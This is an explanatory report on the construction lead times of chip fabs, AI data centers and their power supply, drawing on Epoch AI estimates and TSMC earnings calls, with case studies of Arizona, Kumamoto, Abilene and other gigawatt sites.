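# Construction lead times for chip fabs, data centers and power plants, and the pace of AI

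## Why does AI still have a physical scale-up stage?

A construction lead time is the time between a credible commitment to build something and the moment it works at useful volume. For AI, this applies to chip factories, data centers, power lines and power plants. They matter because an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, but it runs only on specialized chips, housed in a building with a large, steady supply of electricity. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and many public figures in this field are its estimates because the companies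 disclose little.

### The path from invention to wide use

Scholars of innovation usually divide the path from an invention to its wide use into stages. One version has five: research, which shows that something is possible; engineering, which turns it into a reliable product; scale-up, in which firms build the capacity to make or run it in quantity; regulation, in which it gets the approvals it needs; and market uptake. The boundaries between stages are blurry. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the literature, found no agreed definitions, and used two long phases instead. One runs from the first laboratory prototype to the first commercial sale, and the other from that sale to the year when the number in use reaches a fifth of its peak.

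The liquid-crystal television was the quickest of the 13 technologies in the sample. It went on sale five years after its invention in 1988, a period that roughly covers research and engineering. It took another 15 years for the number of sets in use to reach a fifth of its peak. Those 15 years include the scale-up, when manufacturers built factories for the panels, but also the time millions of households took to decide whether to replace their old televisions, and the dates don't show how much time each took. The median for the whole process was 32 years across all 13 technologies, and the sample left out failures. The stages also overlap. Bell Laboratories had a silicon solar cell in 1954 and was using it to power telephone lines in Georgia a year later. Yet grid-connected solar power took 37 years from that first cell to reach the market, and research on it continues.

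Ordinary software has almost no scale-up stage, because the developer can copy a finished program for next to nothing and customers run it on their own computers. The largest AI models are too big for those computers, so the seller has to own or rent the machines that run them.

### What a running copy occupies

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, the numbers set during training. At half a byte per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes. In the example, the model runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia processors.

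To answer a request, the chips first process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then produce the answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time. For each token, they have to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory again, plus a cache of the conversation so far, which takes about 280 megabytes per user for an 8,000-token prompt. Memory speed limits this second step and leaves much of the arithmetic capacity unused.

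Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights is shared among them. In the simplest version of Epoch AI's calculation, this raises total output until a rack has about 870 simultaneous users. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully used, and each additional user slows down the rest. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, closer to what AI agents need when writing software, the limit falls to 130 users. After further refinements and calibration against measured runs, Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 output tokens per second per rack for the shorter prompts. The numbers would differ for other models, and outsiders know little about the internals of the leading closed ones, but the same method of calculation applies. Copying a model's weights doesn't increase output without another rack to run the copy.

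The same limit applies worldwide. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 would be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. The gap between those figures means that better software can substitute for a good deal of hardware.

AI skips part of the scale-up because a new model doesn't need its own factory. Unlike a television panel factory, which makes only television panels, a rack that serves one model can also serve its successor. A new model therefore has the whole installed fleet available from the start, and more construction is needed only when demand outgrows that fleet, as it has kept doing. Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that running a model of any given capability is rapidly getting cheaper, but larger models and the customers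 they attract have more than used up the savings.

### From wafer to token

Chipmaking begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a chip factory, or fab, processes the wafer. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etch away the exposed material, and begin again with the next layer. The process takes hundreds of sequential steps. At the end, a machine cuts the wafer into separate chips, called dies, and testing identifies the defective ones. The share that passes is called the yield.

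AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of it. TSMC then joins processor and memory, in a step called advanced packaging, to make the finished part, an accelerator. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a processor and six memory stacks in one package. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the main form of advanced packaging in 2025. Other customers use too little of either to free up much supply, so making more accelerators requires more memory and packaging capacity.

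Accelerators go into servers, and servers go into racks. Nvidia's 72-processor rack is a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a typical rack in a non-AI data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to flow through metal plates fixed to the chips and pass the heat to water, which carries it to chillers outdoors. An older data center therefore cannot install these racks without being refitted. Ostrovsky reports that the chips themselves use less than half of an AI data center's power, and cooling uses much of the rest.

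A data center can't produce tokens until it has electricity, which reaches the building through a substation that steps it down from the high voltage of the transmission lines. The electricity comes from the public grid, a generator on the site, or both. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas turbines and add a grid connection as it grew.

Different companies own the links in the supply chain, and each expands on its own schedule. According to Epoch AI's overview of chips, production scales "only as fast as the slowest link". This also applies beyond the chip factory, since accelerators sit unused without power.

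### What compute is for, and what "pace" means

Compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, is used for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model. Experiments are the trial runs, failed attempts and unreleased models that come before it. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

By Ostrovsky's round numbers, a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations and a typical reply around 10^14. One run therefore takes about as much computation as a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs take only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and that experiments account for most of the rest.

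The split between making models and serving users depends on whose compute one counts. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, after research and development took more the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) concludes that inference probably accounts for most of AI's electricity use. It gives the example that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 0.2% of the electricity AI-focused data centers consumed in 2025. That figure covers one final run and no experiments, so it understates what a leading developer uses for research. The conclusion may well still hold for the world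 as a whole, because OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably had less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The three uses compete for the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to cut costs. This ability to move chips between jobs is one reason "the pace of AI" is ambiguous. It can mean how often better models appear, how fast the total stock of compute grows, or how many people and firms can use the models, and these can change at different rates.

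The total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute rose 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The hardware people need also depends heavily on how they use AI. Our World in Data cites about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query and around 50 for an agent's task with extended reasoning, so one person who delegates work to agents can use as much hardware as a hundred who chat.

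New models depend least directly on construction. A company short of chips can temporarily give its researchers priority over its customers, or find a method that needs less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. A late power plant therefore first limits total compute, and how the owner divides that compute determines whether users or researchers are affected.

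### Power, stock and the critical path

Planners measure a data center's size in gigawatts, the rate at which it draws electricity, and its consumption in terawatt-hours, the total it uses over time. One gigawatt running continuously for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours. Seattle uses about 9 terawatt-hours a year, an average of one gigawatt, but its peak is about 1.7 gigawatts. Engineers have to size wires, transformers and generators for the peak, so lead times depend on gigawatts. The yearly total is a better guide to fuel use and emissions. According to Our World in Data, which uses International Energy Agency figures, AI-focused data centers used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, which works out to an average of nearly 18 gigawatts.

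Computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. As chips do more work per watt, each gigawatt supports more H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a bit more than ninefold. Epoch AI puts the increase in H100-equivalents at about 17-fold.

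OpenAI's figures put its compute at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including 1.3 gigawatts added that year. Construction delays reduce additions but leave existing compute running. In a slow-growing industry, a year without additions would have little effect, but it would have left OpenAI with about a third of the compute it had at the end of 2025. Sales figures don't settle how much compute is running, either. Epoch AI warns that its data track chips shipped, which are deployed later and in some cases may never run.

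A lead time is hard to interpret without knowing when it starts and ends. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go "from empty land to operational in under two years", but this excludes the search for land and any time spent waiting for a grid connection before construction started.

Several of these lead times overlap in any project, and the longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the earliest finish date. At a hypothetical site, permits take 6 months, the building takes another 18, chips arrive 12 months after they are ordered, and the grid connection takes 48 months. The site opens in month 48, even if the building is finished half a year early. If the owner instead installs gas turbines that take 30 months, the site opens in month 30 and the turbines become the critical path. If the turbines take only 20 months, the site opens in month 24,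 when the building is finished. Ordering the chips sooner would not help in any of these cases, though it could if chip factories were full and the wait had grown to three years.

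## How long does it take to expand chip production?

TSMC needs two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two years to ramp it up, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). A new fab therefore takes three to five years from the start of the project to full output, compared with less than two for the largest data centers.

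A new generation of chip technology takes longer. The industry labels generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones, though the labels no longer measure any part of the chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the generation after 2-nanometer takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. Most of the extra AI chips that customers want today use existing generations, so three to five years is the more useful range here.

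### Building a fab, step by step

A fab's site requirements are hard to meet. The site should be near an international airport, because most of the industry's products travel by air, but far enough from runways, railways and highways that vibration doesn't disturb the machines. Suppliers of gases and chemicals also need land nearby. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, adds that a modern fab may use about five million gallons of water a day and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes.

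In Taiwan, officials often prepare industrial land before anyone asks for it. When TSMC's construction team visited the mayor of Tainan in late 2025, the city could promise to hand over a site within three months, according to *台積電宣布臺南蓋3奈米新廠 南市府積極協助建廠行政程序* (莊, 2026). TSMC and the city signed the land contract in June 2026, and TSMC has since started building a 2-nanometer fab there. The roughly half a year between the visit and the contract doesn't include the time the city had already spent drawing up an industrial zone, taking the plan through review by the interior ministry and developing the land.

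American builders face more steps after they choose a site. Clean Air Act permits take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to a 2017 White House report that VerWey cites. The Environmental Protection Agency has since set itself a target of six months. State and city reviews are additional and may happen at the same time or afterward. VerWey also warned that federal subsidies could bring a fab under the National Environmental Policy Act. Full impact statements under that law took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but that average covers federal projects of every kind, and in 2024 Congress exempted many subsidized fabs from the review. It is therefore a poor guide to how long a chipmaker would wait now.

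Contractors next put up the shell, which is the building itself, and the cleanroom, a hall of filtered air for the machines. According to figures from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, reported by Semiconductor Digest, a very large fab has about 40,000 square meters of cleanroom and takes 30 to 40 million hours of labor, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 5,600 miles of cable to build. The building costs $4 billion to $6 billion out of a total of more than $20 billion, and most of the rest pays for machines.

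There are around 2,000 of these machines, called tools, and each needs about 50 connections for things such as power, gases and water. The largest are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete by January 2026, and the tools were due to go in during the year, Wei told analysts in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, about 18 to 20 months after the building was complete.

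Part of that time goes to qualification, when engineers send the first wafers through the entire process to check that the machines work together. The industry calls this run "first silicon". The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a survey of the world's fabs, counts a plant as "in production" from this run onward, so a production start date can fall long before the fab contributes much to supply.

The yield ramp comes last. Each wafer takes weeks or months to process, so engineers wait that long to find out whether a change has raised the yield. TSMC's 2-nanometer generation entered high-volume production at two Taiwanese sites in the fourth quarter of 2025. It made up 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Revenue trails output somewhat, because TSMC gets paid when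 it ships, but the generation was still a small part of the business three quarters after the official start. TSMC expects to more than double its annual capacity in 2027.

### Why estimates of building time differ

VerWey used a commercial database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The mean was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781).

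The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when it built 95 fabs.

VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permitting, but the data are weak evidence for this because they count from the start of construction, when a builder should already have most of its permits. Some reviews delay work already under way, and a fab may need new approvals when it changes its equipment. Still, the extra 250 days after groundbreaking probably have other causes too. Lack of practice is a likely one, since a country that starts two fabs a year has fewer experienced crews than one that starts nine or ten.

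The averages for the 2010s may also be too low. VerWey included only fabs that had begun production by December 2020, so the sample would exclude a project that started in 2018 and ran late. It also mixes leading-edge fabs with plants for older kinds of chips and leaves out expansions of existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, estimated at an industry symposium that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permitting and design to the first wafer production. For Taiwan, he gave the example of a very large fab that was built in about 20 months.

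The two sources are reasonably consistent for the United States. VerWey's 918 days are about 30 months, which leaves eight of Exyte's 38 months for design and permits. They conflict for Taiwan, where VerWey's average of 21 months without permits is longer than Exyte's 20 months with them. Blaschitz was describing a single Taiwanese project, probably one he chose because it was fast, and a typical fab there would take longer by Exyte's count. He attributed Taiwan's faster pace to experience, saying that construction drawings there leave out half of what Western drawings contain because the crews "do it every day".

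The timelines in both sources end when wafer production starts. Adding Wei's one to two years for ramping up production brings the total to somewhat more than four to five years for a new American fab, from the first permit application to full output, and roughly three to four years for a fast one in Taiwan.

### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC built its first fabs in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, at nearly the same time. It announced the Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024, but in July 2023 it moved that date to 2025. It announced the Kumamoto fab in November 2021 and began production there by the end of 2024, as planned.

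The Arizona fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, and Kumamoto started volume production late in the same year. Arizona beat its revised date and just met its original one, although most accounts describe it as late. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, for example, listed a one-year delay in Arizona alongside delays at Intel's site in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas.

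TSMC began building its Arizona fab in spring 2021 and took about three and a half years to reach volume production there. Its Kumamoto fab, where construction began in April 2022, took a little over two and a half. The first tools reached Arizona in December 2022, less than two years into the project, and the remaining two years went to installing them and getting the process to work. That matches the reason TSMC gave in 2023 for the delay, a shortage of workers with the skills to install such specialized equipment. TSMC sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

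The Arizona fab also makes more advanced chips than Kumamoto. Its 5-nanometer-family chips require EUV machines, while Kumamoto's specialty chips use older processes with fewer steps and simpler tools. Some of Arizona's extra year would therefore have been necessary wherever the fab was built, but nobody outside TSMC can say how much.

TSMC seems to have learned from its first attempt. Wei said in January 2026 that the defect rate in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's, and TSMC has brought forward the schedule for its second fab there. He added that permits still take time, and TSMC was then applying for those it needed to start a fourth fab and a packaging plant on the site.

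### Quicker ways to add output

A chipmaker can respond to demand without building a new fab. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips, which is possible because neighboring generations share much of their equipment. It is also shifting work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines and trying to get more wafers out of each.

These measures seem to have helped a good deal. The 3-nanometer generation brought in 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, while the company's total revenue grew from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. Sales of 3-nanometer wafers therefore rose by roughly 60% in nine months, before any of the new 3-nanometer fabs had opened. Higher prices, more expensive products and sales from stock may account for part of the increase. Even so, the gain is large for nine months, which is barely enough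 time to lay a new fab's foundations.

However, the supply of convertible tools is limited. A machine that moves to 3-nanometer work stops making 5-nanometer chips, which still bring in 28% of wafer revenue. Many AI accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, are in the 5-nanometer family. Conversion helps most where the older chips serve markets with weaker demand, such as cheap phones, and helps less as AI buyers start to want both generations.

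Installing tools in an existing building also saves time. A shell costs much less than the machines, and the owner can put off deciding what to make in it. TSMC was already building its second Kumamoto fab in January 2026 when Wei said the choice of technology would depend on customers, and by April it had settled on 3-nanometer chips. But a company can install tools right away only if it has spare cleanroom space. When a JPMorgan analyst suggested in April that cleanroom space was a constraint, Wei answered that TSMC was speeding up both construction and tool purchases. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers so it can reuse the space.

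Advanced packaging is also in short supply. In July Wei said that TSMC's "packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed a competing method, because more packaging elsewhere would allow TSMC to sell more wafers. The company used to spend less than 10% of its capital budget on advanced packaging. It now spends 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, mask making and a few other items combined.

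Packages are also growing, which uses up some of the new capacity because a plant can make fewer large packages than small ones. TSMC already makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area. A cheaper method for very large packages was on a pilot line in April, and Wei expected production "a couple of years later".

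Production of high-bandwidth memory can't expand independently of the processor fabs either. Each stack sits on a base chip that manages the memory above it, and Wei listed these base chips among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. To build more stacks, a memory maker may therefore need wafers from the same production lines as AI processors.

### Waiting for machines and memory

Chipmakers can add tools only as fast as toolmakers can build them. Wei told reporters in June 2026 that TSMC was short of equipment for advanced chips and that toolmakers blamed their own suppliers for a lack of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). According to a Morgan Stanley analyst on TSMC's July call, ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its capacity for EUV machines in 2028. Chipmakers that want more of these machines than ASML can already make would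 have to wait at least about a year and a half, and then install them.

TSMC's statements about the supply of chipmaking equipment are not quite consistent. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, and in October that equipment was in tight supply. Each time, he attributed his confidence to TSMC planning with its suppliers far in advance. Both statements could be true if TSMC has already secured its delivery slots, in which case the shortage falls mainly on rivals that ordered later. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst raised the opposite worry, that competitors would take the slots.

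Memory makers such as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron tend to build very large fabs, so the best comparison in the CSET study is its group of plants that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. These took an average of 655 days in China, 664 in South Korea and 666 in Japan, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. That is close to the average for all fabs, so size doesn't seem to slow construction much. As with processors, these times exclude permits and the ramp to full production, and HBM also needs equipment to stack and test the chips.

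Memory was scarce in 2026, and TSMC blamed the higher prices for weaker sales of computers and low-end phones. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected computer makers to respond by using less memory in each machine, which would free some supply for AI without a new fab.

### TSMC's expansion in 2026

By June, customers wanted more chips than TSMC could supply, and Wei called the year's growth "insane". At a trade show in September, Cliff Hou, a senior vice president who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, estimated that demand for chipmaking equipment in July was 1.9 times its level at the end of 2025 (도, 2026, *AI칩 수요폭발 이정도였나…TSMC “공장 20개 짓는데도 턱없이 부족”*). Toolmakers can't double their output in seven months. Hou added that TSMC had four to five times as much construction under way as in the past, and that both Taiwan and the United States were short of construction workers.

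Reports of TSMC's October earnings call differ on how many plants the company is building. *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (吳, 2026) says nearly 20, while *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (三立新聞網, 2026) says nearly 25. 张's article has 25 in its summary and nearly 20 in its transcript. The lower number is probably right, because TSMC's C.C. Wei broke it down into 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19. The count includes packaging plants as well as fabs, and they will not all open together, since Wei spoke of building them over the next few years.

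Four of the projects are 3-nanometer fabs. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a chip generation once it reached a planned level, and Wei described the new fabs as an exception for AI.

| Fab | Progress during 2026 | Volume production due |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | Announced in April | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete by January, tools then moving in | Third quarter of 2027 |
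| Tainan, second addition | Announced in October | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | Under construction in January, 3-nanometer process chosen by April | 2028 |

The Tainan dates seem too short to be full construction times. TSMC announced the first addition only 9 to 14 months before production is due. No one could build a fab from bare ground in that time, so the work must have been well advanced when TSMC announced it. The fab announced in October is due to start production 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is still less than Wei's two to three years but close to Exyte's fast Taiwanese example. TSMC's existing cluster in Tainan helps because suppliers and experienced crews are already there, and the company may have started the design and ordered tools before it told investors. Announcement dates are therefore a poor starting point for measuring lead times. They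 can also come too early, as with plants that a company promises years before it breaks ground. According to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026), neither the company nor the city has disclosed the new fab's capacity, so outsiders can't yet work out how many AI chips it will add.

Even a large capital budget adds little to TSMC's chip supply in the year the company spends it. TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and in July it raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. If a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, the fabs that reached it in 2026 were started between about 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the shortage partly reflects plans TSMC made before anyone knew how large the demand for AI would be. Most of the record 2026 budget will add to supply in 2028 or later, though money spent on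 converting production lines or equipping finished fab shells will do so sooner.

Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027 and demand to remain strong until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip along the way. He has an obvious interest in forecasting strong demand, but he also has reasons to be cautious. In July he said that each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, and if TSMC built for all of them it would be left with idle fabs. He said such a misjudgment would be a "big disaster" for the company.

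TSMC therefore checks whether its customers will be able to use the chips. It tracks the progress of their data centers, and by October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American sites. The teams came back with good reports. In January, Wei had also asked the big cloud companies about electricity, and they told him that they had started arranging it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. The cloud companies want TSMC to build more, so they had little reason to emphasize their own delays. But they also pay for chips that sit idle, and they kept raising their orders through the year.

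### China: plenty of power, few chips

China builds fabs quickly, and it built more in the 2010s than Taiwan and the United States combined. It is still short of AI chips because its chipmakers are limited by their tools and manufacturing processes. Export controls have kept ASML's EUV machines out of the country, so Chinese chipmakers have to print their finest patterns with older equipment, which takes more steps and tends to give lower yields. VerWey noted that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China, so the number of fabs there is a poor guide to what a Chinese AI company can buy.

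Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. More electricity would not close the gap unless Huawei also had more chips.

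The comparison covers two sites rather than two countries. China may spread its chips over more places, and Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad. Still, the gap between the sites is large. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the leading site had 7% of today's record a little over two years ago, around the time SpaceX's earlier data center, Colossus 1, began operating.

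## How long does it take to build a large AI data center?

The fastest large AI campuses have gone from land clearing to a gigawatt of power in about 15 to 29 months, roughly half the three to five years TSMC needs to bring a new fab to full output. A campus also opens in stages, so its first building can run chips while the last is still under construction. These times leave out the earlier work, when the developer has usually found the land, applied for permits and spent some time waiting for a grid connection.

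### From cleared land to running chips

A gigawatt campus needs a very large site. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, covers 1,200 acres (DataCenterNews, *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth*, 2025). Meta's Hyperion campus in rural Louisiana began with 2,250 acres, which Fortune (2026) describes as a strip nearly five miles long and a mile wide.

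State and local authorities issue the building, water and air permits. Data centers normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and gas turbines need one too. Approval can be quick. Crusoe, the company building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, applied in 2024 to put a 360-megawatt gas plant on the site and had approval six days later, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects.

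Crews then level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell. Outside, they install chillers or cooling towers, rows of backup generators and a substation. Inside, they fit out the building with cables, coolant pipes, racks, network equipment, and the switchgear that routes power and cuts it off in a fault. In the last stage, commissioning, engineers test everything together under load.

These steps overlap. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering racks in June 2025, months before the interior work on the first building was finished. By late September that building was in full operation, with about 50,000 Nvidia processors.

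Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. Because idle chips tie up much more money than an empty hall, developers have good reason to start building early.

Developers also have good reason to build in phases. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first started operating in September 2025, the second in December, two more in May 2026 and another two in September. It estimates that the last two started around the beginning of November. If Crusoe had opened all eight together in November, OpenAI would have lost the equivalent of nearly five months of computing on the full campus.

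Phasing also lets a developer use the power already available at a site. At Abilene, an existing 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and later expanded, was enough for the first two buildings while crews built a gigawatt substation for the rest.

### How Epoch AI dates a construction site

Most public figures on build times come from Epoch AI's database. It covers 99 sites and an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

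The researchers follow each site by satellite. Free images, taken every few days, show cleared land and new roofs. The researchers also buy images in which a pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, so they can count the fans on the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much power the computers can use, which is called IT power. Total facility power, which includes the cooling itself, is usually about 1.2 times IT power at the big cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

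The method produced an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Its estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. They now expect 80% of their IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

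Epoch AI records when construction starts, when a data center first operates, and when its total facility power reaches one gigawatt. It dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing or building work. It dates first operation from the first sign of electrical load, or from a finished building with its power and cooling equipment in place. Without direct evidence of operation, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power is missing.

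That assumption looks too short for many recent buildings. Building 4 at Abilene had its roof by September 2025 and probably started running in late May 2026, about eight months later. At New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the roof of building 11 was complete in May 2025 and the building was running by late December, more than seven months later. These dates are estimates too, and it is especially hard to tell when Amazon's buildings start running because they have no cooling fans outside. The June 2025 start date for the first seven buildings at New Carlisle is based on the state of their roofs. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud chief said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which fits the estimate.

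For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects its operating dates to be correct to within three months, and its compute estimates to within a factor of 1.3, 80% of the time. For other sites, it allows six months and a factor of 1.5. Errors can be larger, as they were for Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. In June 2026, Epoch AI's database listed Prometheus at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, a world record at the time. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave 419,000 for the same month. Part of the new evidence was an infrared drone video from August that showed glowing roof vents on some buildings and dark ones on others.

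### The five sites due to reach a gigawatt in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years for large American sites. The lower figure was a projection by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. The article forecast that five sites would reach a gigawatt in 2026.

New Carlisle was due to reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power in January but did so in March, when its IT power rose to 910 megawatts, or about 1.1 gigawatts for the whole facility. Cleanview's separate analysis of satellite images gives the same month. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1 gigawatt in February but did so in the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in April and 946 megawatts in June.

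The Abilene data center was due in July. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or nearly 0.9 gigawatts of facility power. The last two would bring the total to almost 1.2 gigawatts. Their November start date is extrapolated from the pace of an earlier building. Abilene has therefore probably reached a gigawatt, but nobody has confirmed it.

The other two sites did not reach a gigawatt on schedule. Prometheus was due to do so in May, but the latest database entry lists it at 676 megawatts of IT power, which is less than a gigawatt in total even with generous overhead. On its current schedule it will pass a gigawatt in the first half of 2027 or soon after. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, was borderline from the start. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows it complete at 636 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.8 to 0.9 gigawatts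 in total. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but their tenant is unknown.

Two of the five sites reached a gigawatt in 2026, and a third probably did. All three were later than forecast, though New Carlisle's two-month delay is within the margin of error. The time from land clearing to a gigawatt was about 15 months at Colossus 2, 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene.

Prometheus will take around five years, counting from April 2022, when Meta cleared the first land there. This is a poor measure of how long a gigawatt campus takes when the owner wants one from the start, because Meta cleared that land before ChatGPT came out and later added leased halls and rows of tents to reach its target.

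### Announced and actual dates

The table compares announced or forecast dates with what happened at five sites. The dates for the remaining two come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Meta Hyperion*.

| Site | Work began | First operation | Announced or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
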